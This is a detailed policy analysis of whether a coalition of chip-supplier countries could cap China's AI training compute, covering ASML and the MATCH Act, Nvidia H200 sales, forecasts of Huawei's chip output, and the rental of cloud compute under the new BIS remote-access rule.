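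ASML could lose substantial revenue from tighter restrictions on China. Chinese customers accounted for 29.1% of its sales in 2025, or about €9.5 billion, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which cites the company's annual report. The share fell to 19% in the first nine months of 2026. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, estimates that a full ban on servicing in China could reduce revenue by 14–15%, according to IO+. That estimate probably includes lost sales of new machines. Servicing and upgrades bring in about 25% of ASML's sales worldwide, so China would have to account for well over half of that business for a servicing ban alone to reduce revenue this much.

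A loss of that size would be around €4.7 billion a year at 2025 sales, roughly a tenth of what TSMC is spending on factories and equipment in 2026, so the coalition could afford to compensate ASML. But compensation would not settle the Dutch objection that a foreign legislature is making their export policy, or protect other Dutch companies from Chinese retaliation.

Some evidence supports Jetten's warning about Chinese innovation. Local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China has grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to a Bernstein estimate cited by the Hindustan Times. But ASML was still selling most of its DUV models there during that time, so continued sales do not prevent local suppliers from growing. How much the warning matters depends on how long the restriction has to last. If Nick Brown is right that China cannot make good DUV machines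 in large numbers until the 2030s, speeding up that work would do little harm to a restriction of three or four years, but could do a lot to one meant to last for decades.

Jetten has ruled out siding with Beijing against Washington. But his foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, visited Beijing on November 25, 2026, and endorsed a joint declaration that reaffirmed the importance of consultations between the Netherlands and China on export controls. These consultations give China a regular opportunity to argue for exceptions, though they do not make the Netherlands disloyal to the other supplier countries.

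### Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Tokyo Electron earns an even bigger share of its revenue in China than ASML does. The Japanese government licenses the company's exports under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. Dutch and Japanese controls depend on each other. If the Netherlands blocked sales of immersion lithography machines to China and Japan did not, Nikon could take some of the orders, although it would need time to expand production.

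South Korea's position is more complicated because its two memory companies both sell to China and manufacture there. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes ordinary memory chips in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian. These factories need a steady supply of foreign tools. The companies had standing American permission to bring in American tools until the end of 2025, when the United States replaced it with annual approvals. South Korea controls exports under its Foreign Trade Act and separately restricts transfers of technology it considers vital to the nation. But the limit on selling HBM to China is an American rule, adopted in December 2024, that covers memory made in Korea with American tools. The coalition's control over HBM therefore depends on an American rule that South Korea tolerates. A Korean government that wanted to protect the factories in China would have reason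 to resist a stricter rule.

Taiwan controls exports of what it calls strategic high-tech commodities, and in June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to the list of buyers for whom Taiwanese companies need a license. By then TSMC had already made nearly three million dies for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, according to McGuire in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The suspected intermediary was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied any business relationship with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo in 2024 after researchers found a TSMC-made die in a Huawei processor.

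Each Ascend 910C uses two of these dies, so three million are enough for 1.5 million chips. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100, so the whole batch would be equivalent to about 900,000 H100s if Huawei had enough HBM to finish the chips. A fifth of that computing power could perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, more than the illustrative cap of 5 × 10²⁶. So even if all five governments agreed, one company's failure to find out who its real customer was could defeat the cap.

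### The MATCH Act

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), which senators from both parties introduced in April, would give allies a deadline to match American controls. Its sponsors want to "level the global playing field" (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act*, 2026), because an American toolmaker gains nothing by giving up a sale that a Dutch or Japanese competitor then makes.

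Under the bill, American officials first list the chipmaking tools that China and other "countries of concern" cannot make in sufficient quality and number to meet 75% of their demand. The list must include every immersion DUV machine and the tools that make the vertical connections in HBM. Officials then ask each allied country that makes such tools to deny them to all of China, and to deny a much wider range of goods to Chinese factories that make advanced chips. If an ally has not done so by the deadline, the US Commerce Department applies American controls to that ally's exports.

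Such a rule is extraterritorial because one state restricts goods made in another if they use its technology. The bill covers foreign goods with any controlled American content, and goods containing chips presumably designed or made with American technology. Almost every modern machine contains such chips, so ASML could hardly avoid the rule by replacing a few parts. The United States also has more direct leverage over ASML, whose subsidiary Cymer makes DUV light sources in San Diego.

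A House committee approved a version with a slower timetable, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026):

| | Senate bill | House text |
|---|---|---|
| Officials identify tools and factories | 60 days | 90 days |
| Allies must have matching controls | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Latest deadline with extension | 240 days | 300 days |
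| Expiry of the law | None given | Five years |

The waiting period gives Chinese fabs time to stockpile. At the recent rate of about 90 immersion machines a year, they could import another 37 in 150 days or 74 in 300. They already have at least 340 DUV machines by one estimate, so the longer delay could increase their stock by about a fifth. IO+ reports that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion.

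Servicing matters more than new sales in the first few years. IO+ reports that yields at Chinese fabs would decline within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. But Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography specialist quoted by the Hindustan Times, expects that a Chinese company would respond by hiring ASML's local staff and taking the machines apart to learn from them.

Both versions of the bill started with strict rules on servicing, which negotiators have since relaxed. In December 2026, leaders in both chambers agreed to attach the bill to the annual defense package, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that companies would now need American permission to service restricted tools but would not face an outright ban. How much this reduces Chinese output would depend on how many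 licenses the Commerce Department grants.

The Senate bill also exempts existing factories in China from its countrywide controls if a company from outside the countries of concern owns and runs them. Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants fit this description, though the bill does not name either company. The exemption makes it easier to get South Korea to agree, but inspectors would have to make sure that tools sent to those plants stayed there.

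### European objections

Stanciuc (2026) reported on November 18, in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, that the Dutch government considers the bill's reach unacceptable between partners. Jetten called it "disproportionate" on November 27 and, according to a Reuters report that Global Times cites, "extremely unwise" on December 2. He planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

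Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands at a meeting of EU trade ministers on November 30, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relays reporting by POLITICO. Germany has its own stake because two of ASML's main suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said after the meeting that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He told the US trade representative and commerce secretary the same, according to Mediafax's *O lege americană privind exporturile către China provoacă tensiuni cu UE*, which draws on Reuters.

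The French trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, told Bloomberg that "all European Union instruments remain available", but that France would not "react impulsively". These include the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 law that lets the EU retaliate with tariffs and other trade restrictions. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, wanted to stop the bill first and leave any joint response until later.

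Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026) reports that Šefčovič also said European controls were effective and that there was "no leakage". Exporters may well be following the rules, but even perfect compliance would not stop China from making AI chips, because it makes them with DUV machines. European governments want to keep the most advanced tools out of China, while the bill's supporters want to stop Chinese production of advanced chips. A restriction on AI would need something closer to the supporters' goal.

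### The United States as a member

Critics of the MATCH Act complain that Washington wants ASML to give up sales to China while letting Nvidia sell there. American policy on Nvidia's chips has changed several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 by requiring a license, and in July it said it would grant the licenses. On December 8 it announced that it would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20.

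Under a January 2026 rule, US officials would review each application to export the H200 and similar chips to China, rather than presume they would refuse it. Shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity a company sold to American customers, the chips had to pass independent tests in the United States, and they were subject to a 25% tariff as they passed through the country, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

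McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. The sales also undercut the American ban on exporting high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China separately, because each H200 contains six stacks of it. The 600,000 chips waiting in Hong Kong hold 3.6 million stacks. Korean officials could fairly object that SK Hynix is barred from selling China memory that Nvidia can sell inside a processor.

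The administration defends the policy much as Jetten defended ASML. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had argued that keeping American chips out of China could help Chinese competitors, and Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, said the sales would strengthen American technology. McGuire replies that Huawei is falling further behind, so there is little competition to hold off.

In November 2026 Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200 chips to China, without explaining why. It had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the previous quarter. The American licensing policy was still in place, and Beijing had already limited imports to encourage the use of Chinese processors, as Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports. The coalition's denial of chips therefore depended partly on decisions by China and Nvidia, which either could reverse.

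Congress may make American policy somewhat steadier. The AI Overwatch Act, another part of the defense package, would ban sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. The administration already refuses to license those chips, and the ban as Eastland describes it would not stop sales of the H200, which is one generation older. The president can also trade away controls in negotiations with Beijing. According to Amuse on X, Trump agreed in 2025 to suspend for a year a rule extending American restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies.

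### Pax Silica

The closest thing to a common agreement among supplier countries is Pax Silica, a group that the US State Department launched in December 2025. Its members declare that they will work together on secure supply chains for AI, from minerals and chips to data centers and energy, and protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. The declaration neither lists goods that members must refuse to sell nor limits the AI systems they may build.

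Japan and South Korea have joined the declaration, and Taiwan has expressed support, according to the trade magazine Bits&Chips. The Dutch government said early on that it intended to join, but held off signing until the EU was on board. Joining shows goodwill, but it would not require the Dutch to stop any DUV sales they allow now.

### Agreement or American jurisdiction

An extraterritorial rule is faster than an agreement and applies the same standard to every supplier. It can also lead to an agreement, as it did when the Dutch took over the licensing of ASML's two immersion models. The Senate bill is designed for this possibility. Washington could lift its controls on an ally that adopted equivalent ones, and would reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened them.

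But a coalition that rests on American jurisdiction depends on American policy staying strict. If Washington relaxed its rule, Dutch and Korean companies could sell unless their own governments prohibited it. An agreement would give the allies their own laws to fall back on and could also bind the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so an agreement could require Taiwan to refuse to export the chip for Chinese buyers. Taiwan would be very unlikely to do that alone because it depends on American military support.

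American jurisdiction is even less suited to enforcing the other half of an AI restriction, the limits on members' own developers. The Commerce Department can stop a Dutch machine from going to Shanghai. It can also threaten to withhold chips from a Japanese or Korean laboratory that trains too large a model, but it has no inspectors there and would need the local government's help to learn that the laboratory had done so. Governments that already resent American control over their exports may be reluctant to help.

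Several developments would show that the coalition was failing:

- The EU forbids ASML to comply with an American control, as its 1996 blocking statute allows it to do for foreign laws that it lists.
- American officials certify an ally's weaker controls as equivalent, or routinely approve licenses to service machines in fabs that make AI chips.
- China's share of toolmakers' sales jumps after the members announce a deadline, as ASML's did after 2022.
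- One member's companies take orders that another member's companies had to refuse.
- HBM or dies made after a ban turn up in new Chinese processors.
- Washington licenses large numbers of AI chips for China again, and Beijing lets them in.

Renewed chip sales would do the most damage in the short term. Selling three million H200s in a year would raise the computing power available to Chinese users from about 6 million H100-equivalents to 9 million, and the United States could approve the sales without asking any other member.

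## How many AI chips China can make alone

If the coalition stopped selling chips to China, Chinese companies would still have the chips that China makes. Huawei designs most of these, SMIC makes the logic dies, and the memory maker CXMT is trying to supply the HBM. In a study updated in September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would produce 1.5 million Ascend AI chips that year, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia would produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would therefore be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at most.

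### From wafers to computing power

A forecast like this starts with the scarcest component, as before, but it also has to subtract what factories lose to defects:

$$\text{H100-equivalents} = \min\left(\frac{\text{good logic dies}}{\text{dies per chip}},\ \frac{\text{good HBM stacks}}{\text{stacks per chip}},\ \text{packaging capacity}\right) \times \text{packaging yield} \times \text{speed relative to an H100}$$

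Yield is the share of a factory's output that works. It falls steeply as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In Epoch AI's example, a 137 mm² phone chip has a 70% yield. At the same defect density, an 800 mm² die would yield only 12% (0.7 to the power of 800/137).

Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 mm², and the newer Ascend 950 has two of about 400 mm². The same formula gives yields of 18% for the larger dies and 35% for the smaller ones. Huawei probably shrank the dies to raise yields, even though the 950 does less arithmetic than the 910C. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) puts SMIC's reported yields below 50% in 2025, compared with 90% at TSMC.

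### The memory in this year's chips

Epoch AI built up its 2026 figure from the memory Huawei could get:

| Chip | Number | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese, instead of HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM from CXMT and the smaller XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

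Huawei has probably used most of its stockpile of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese firms bought about 13 million HBM stacks before the American controls of December 2024, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of them, or 10.4 million. Huawei's production through 2025 would have used about 7.6 million, including losses in packaging. Each 910C chip needs eight stacks, and a fifth of the chips are lost in packaging, so the remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for 280,000 chips. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 chips because it estimates that memory smuggled in 2025 let Huawei save some of its stockpile, though it calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative.

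Huawei may also be running out of the nearly three million logic dies that TSMC made for it. Epoch AI's production figures imply that Huawei's older chips will have used about that many by the end of 2026, if packaging wastes a fifth of the dies as well. McGuire suspects that SMIC made few or none of the dies in those chips. From 2027, Huawei will probably depend on SMIC for almost all of its logic dies.

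Without foreign memory, Huawei could still make the 950PRs and 240,000 of the 950DTs this year, or about 500,000 H100-equivalents. Only about 120,000 of those H100-equivalents would come from chips with HBM. Epoch AI projects that Huawei's output will stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, counting only chips with Chinese HBM. That projection could be too low if Huawei keeps making chips like the 950PR. Huawei's published plans don't include more such chips, but a severe memory shortage could change those plans.

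### The forecast to 2030

The projection depends most on how quickly CXMT expands its HBM production. Epoch AI uses an industry estimate that CXMT will make 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It also assumes that Huawei's share of this memory falls from 75% to 65% as other Chinese designers compete for it, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. On these assumptions, Huawei makes about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, while Nvidia makes nearly 100 million. If CXMT's expansion ran a year late, Huawei's 2028 output would be roughly half as large.

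Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) says no Chinese company can yet make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume. The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* reports that only 20–30% of CXMT's newest HBM chips work, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. CXMT also has a gross margin of almost 85% on its main business, so moving wafers to HBM means giving up easy profits, though Beijing could insist on it.

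For 2030, Epoch AI considered a deliberately optimistic case in which China processes 2 million memory wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, or 12–18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. That case requires 600,000 HBM wafers a month, about as many as all of CXMT's existing and planned fabs could produce for every kind of memory. Some analysts expect China to reach 1.4 million memory wafers a month. If 30% of those went to HBM, Huawei could make roughly 8 to 13 million H100-equivalents. Both estimates also depend on Epoch AI's guess at the specifications of the 2030 chip.

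If memory supply improved, other steps in production would eventually limit output. Epoch AI assumes that SMIC and the packaging plants can keep up with the memory supply through 2028. If they can't, its figures for AI chips made with Chinese HBM are upper bounds.

McGuire's December 2025 forecast for the Council on Foreign Relations started with the number of chips instead of the memory. His median case had Huawei making 400,000 chips in 2025, 1 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027, and his aggressive case doubled each number. At the chip speeds Epoch AI uses, his two figures for 2026 equal about 630,000 and 1.3 million H100-equivalents, below and above Epoch AI's 880,000. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 was 800,000 chips, the same as McGuire's aggressive case, so his median was probably too low. But even his aggressive case had Huawei falling from 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025 to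 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's chips improve much faster.

### Could China move faster?

Huawei now plans to release the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than previously planned, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). But *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei also admitted it could not make enough chips to meet demand. When memory supply limits production, a new chip raises total computing power only if it does more arithmetic per gigabyte of memory.

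China is also making progress with DUV lithography. 聯合新聞網's *陸製自製DUV首度進自家產線測試 華為扮演統籌者角色*, citing the Financial Times, reports that SMIC has used a Chinese machine to make 7-nanometer chips in tests. Bernstein analyst Lin Qingyuan argues that export controls push Chinese fabs to work with local toolmakers, so progress could be faster than outsiders expect. However, the machine's lens reportedly came from Zeiss, possibly second-hand. Soha's *Cuộc đua máy quang khắc* (2026) reports that UBS expects China to mass-produce immersion DUV machines in two to five years, and that a chipmaker needs at least two years to bring a completely new machine into production. The 20 or so machines planned for 2027 would therefore add little to output before 2029.

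Chipmaking with Chinese EUV machines is further off. Former ASML engineers built a Chinese prototype, using some components from older ASML machines, according to a Reuters investigation summarized in Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025). The machine could produce EUV light but had not made any working chips. Asia Times reports that the official goal is to make chips with it by 2028, but that Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic.

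In 2026 the Chinese startup Langdao Silex showed a prototype EUV light source with an output of 15 watts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* compares this with the roughly 10-watt source in ASML's 2007 demonstration equipment, but notes that Langdao probably measured its output at a point where the reading is higher. ASML took another twelve years to reach commercial products. China could be quicker, since it knows the method works and has hired people who have done it before. But the experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, thinks the announcements may be meant to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless.

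Huawei is working around its lack of EUV with LogicFolding, which stacks two layers of logic to fit more transistors into the same area. Its first phone chip made this way is in mass production, and Huawei claims a 53.5% increase in transistor density, according to the state-run Global Times' *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026). AI chips are much harder to stack because they are larger and hotter. In Epoch AI's yield example, both dies would work in about half of the two-layer stacks made from phone dies, but in only about 1% of stacks made from 800 mm² dies. Huawei doesn't plan to use the method in an Ascend chip until 2030. Stacking also uses more silicon per chip, so it makes each chip more powerful without greatly increasing the total computing power SMIC can produce from each wafer.

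The coalition could make LogicFolding harder by restricting the machines that bond the layers together. Current export controls don't cover most of these machines. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of such machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. The coalition would also need Austria's help, because EV Group, another important supplier, is based there.

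### Training on Chinese chips

Chinese companies have already trained large models on Chinese-designed chips. The AI company iFlytek reported the first one in January 2024. In 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan said it had trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, estimate the size of that run with a standard formula:

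$$6 \times 48\ \text{billion active parameters} \times 35\ \text{trillion tokens} \approx 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Meituan's model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token. The training run would have taken about 33 days. Meituan's account is technically plausible, but nobody outside the company has verified it. The chips were probably similar to Huawei's 910B, an older design for which TSMC made many of the dies. The run is therefore better evidence of Chinese engineering than of what Chinese factories can produce.

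Newer chips would allow larger runs. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could do a run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about 49 days, or anywhere from 33 to 146 days depending on efficiency and breakdowns. They believe this would be enough to pre-train a model on the scale of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The same number of Nvidia GB300s could in theory finish that run in about five days. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to keep their Nvidia chips for their most important training.

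The 49-day estimate implies that a 950DT averages about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, counting time lost to failures. That is 28% of the 4 × 10¹⁴ assumed earlier for an H100, although the 950DT counts as half an H100 by peak speed. Huawei chips counted as one H100-equivalent may therefore do only about 56% as much training work as a real H100.

### A small share of Nvidia's output is enough for a large run

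McGuire takes Huawei's small share as proof that export controls work and should stay. He calculates that even a hundredfold increase in chip production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's computing power. That gap matters for staying ahead of China, but not for preventing a training run of a fixed size, which needs the same amount of computing power however much Nvidia produces.

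The table shows what China could do with a fifth of a single year's Huawei output in 100 days, after the 56% adjustment:

| Huawei's output | H100-equivalents | Largest run (FLOP) | Highest limit exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, chips with Chinese HBM | 120,000 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 2026, all chips | 880,000 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 2028, chips with Chinese HBM | 1 million | 4 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 2030, optimistic case | 12–18 million | 5–7 × 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |

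The 2026 total includes the 950PRs, which Huawei designed for inference. Without them, the largest run would be about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, still above 10²⁶. Chips from Huawei's Chinese rivals would help less with a single run, since they use different software and connections.

None of these difficulties would stop China from breaking a halt set at 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit that Meituan's run already exceeded tenfold. About 1,000 Ascend 950DTs could reach that limit in 100 days, and at 1.5 million chips a year, Huawei makes that many in about six hours. Even if China again put only a fifth of its chips into the run, the coalition would have to keep Huawei's annual output more than 99% below that rate to prevent it from making enough chips in a single year.

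A cap at 10²⁷ would give the coalition a little more time. China would need about 2.6 million H100-equivalents of its own chips to exceed it. ChinaTalk's median estimate was that Chinese firms had made about 900,000 by the end of 2025. If Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese production, as Epoch AI assumes, China will add 1.1 million in 2026. Even without any Nvidia chips, China could probably exceed the cap in 2027 or 2028.

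## Data centers in third countries: rented computing and the Gulf states

Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips abroad, often in countries such as Malaysia that are outside both China and the supplier coalition. These chips count as computing power outside the coalition only until the United States or the host government cuts off the Chinese users, so they can count for either side.

The coalition would have to cut off access before a forbidden training run finished, because neither government could take back a model that a Chinese laboratory had already trained. According to Mondaq's *Post-Recission* (2025), engineers from one Chinese company reportedly carried 80 terabytes of training data to Malaysian data centers so they could train models there and bring them home.

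### How much computing power China rents

*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes several rental deals. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for access to 15,000 B200s, a Blackwell model. Alibaba and ByteDance used data centers in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models. Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity for five to seven years.

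A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so Tencent's chips could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. INF Tech's could perform about 2 × 10²⁵, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. Tan notes that INF Tech would need vastly more chips to train a new frontier model, but its 100-day run would still use 20 times the computing that MIRI's halt would allow. The Tencent deal also shows that the problem isn't limited to countries outside the supplier coalition, since Japan is a member.

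The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that the estimate has rented computing growing from 1 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents during 2027, while China's total grows from 4.6 million to 8.8 million. Renting would therefore account for about 43% of the computing power China adds that year. The institute was calling for tighter limits on cloud access, so the forecast probably describes what would happen without them.

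These figures are uncertain because cloud companies don't publish them. ChinaTalk's analyst asked all four major American cloud providers how much of their computing power serves Chinese firms, and none would give a figure. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, notes that a Chinese customer could legally rent any number of Blackwells, while American licenses reportedly limited each customer to buying 75,000 of the slower H200s.

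Rented chips matter more for large training runs than their share of China's total computing power suggests, because they are in much bigger clusters than Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up a third of the computing power China can use to train its most advanced models, which implies a total of about 3.6 million H100-equivalents. A training run using a fifth of that total could reach 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. Without the rented chips, it could reach 1.7 × 10²⁷. On this narrower count, ending all rentals would keep such a run below a cap of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP but not below Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷.

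Some evidence suggests that Chinese laboratories already train their best models this way. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, says that recent models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group show signs of training on Blackwell chips, which those companies could only have rented or smuggled. In April, ChinaTalk doubted that distant chips would be much use for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data to and from China. A reader replied that this delay is hardly a barrier, which seems right because the chips in a run exchange results with each other inside the data center, and the laboratory only has to send instructions and data. Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

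### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that runs data centers in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). At the price per unit of computing power in the Supermicro smuggling case, that sum would buy the equivalent of about 270,000 H100s, almost enough for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. In late 2024, American officials began investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. The company denies doing so, and the allegation remains unproven.

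Megaspeed's history shows how hard it can be to find out who controls a data center company. Megaspeed began as the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer, according to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026). In March 2023 all its shares went to Huang Le Limited, a British Virgin Islands company. Huang Le is the Chinese name of Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. By November 2023 her shares had passed to a company owned by a Singaporean businessman, and Megaspeed no longer listed her as a director.

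Singapore's government later said she was one of Megaspeed's key controllers when it began investigating in February 2025. It suspected her of giving inaccurate information to play down her role, but found insufficient evidence of a crime. An official who checked only the registered shareholder would have classed Megaspeed as Singaporean.

The New York Times reported that US officials believed Alice Huang was a Chinese spy recruited to influence Nvidia. Beijing rejected the claim, and the US attorney general said the Justice Department had not reached a conclusion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12, 2026, amid questions about his ties to her and about chip exports to China. Nvidia gave no reason in its statement, according to Mint's *Jensen Huang resigns* (2026). Four days later, the Commerce Department issued a remote-access rule that Nvidia had lobbied against.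 About a week after that, according to ChinaTalk, President Trump successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang. ChinaTalk now doubts that the department will enforce the rule.

### From country caps to limits on users

The Biden administration had tried to use its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 to control where AI chips went. The rule gave the United States and 18 allies almost unrestricted access to the chips, barred China and other countries under arms embargoes, and capped the total computing power for dozens of other countries. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) lists India, Israel, Poland and the UAE among the capped countries.

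Under the Commerce Department's AI diffusion rule, small buyers could still import about 1,700 H100s a year without a license. American companies with a general authorization to build abroad would have had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The rule also controlled exports of the most advanced models' weights.

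The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. A replacement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, took effect on November 19. It limits how much computing power foreign data centers can provide to Chinese companies, rather than setting national caps.

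BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to any foreign data center that gives covered companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H100s:

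$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760$$

Companies are covered if they have their headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) includes Russia, Iran and North Korea among these countries.

A data center operator can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips among connected sites, because BIS adds together "linked data centers" that operate as a single facility. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also covers a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies them to one, so a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by hiring a foreign firm. Suppliers have to find out who owns and controls a data center's customers. If the data center won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier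 knows of a violation.

The rule also covers chips that suppliers have already delivered. If a data center starts using them for Chinese customers above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a license, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

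The rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Buyers with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Chips for the UAE also need a license unless the recipients are on an approved list, but *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (The Legal 500, 2026) says BIS will review these applications with a presumption of approval.

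### What the rule leaves out

A Chinese laboratory can still rent up to 760 H100s at one site without triggering the rule. In 100 days, those chips could perform about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly three times MIRI's limit. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP in that time would take more than 380 such sites, and connecting them for a single run would trigger the rule. The rule's threshold is therefore low enough for a frontier cap, but it gives much less protection against inference or generating training data, because separate sites can do that work without a fast connection.

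Computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products or videos, is exempt if the supplier reports this use to BIS. A Chinese social media company could have a large cluster for this purpose and later switch it to training. The switch would be illegal without a license, but someone would have to detect it. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. The electricity data could help reveal a switch, since training and inference use electricity differently.

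According to ChinaTalk, the rule doesn't currently cover data centers inside the United States, so a Chinese company can rent chips in Virginia. Tan thinks Chinese companies generally avoid this because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily there. This gap may matter less for an AI restriction than for export controls, because the United States would be a member and could forbid its data centers to host a run above the cap, whoever the customer was.

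The rule could also fail in court. BIS had advised that providing computing power was not itself an export, and it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its authority to cloud services. The House of Representatives passed the bill, but it has not become law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule. BIS now says that an older rule already required a license if a Chinese company would use more than half of a data center's computing power, so some of the rentals that Tan described in May as "perfectly legal" may have been illegal. BIS has invited violators to report themselves.

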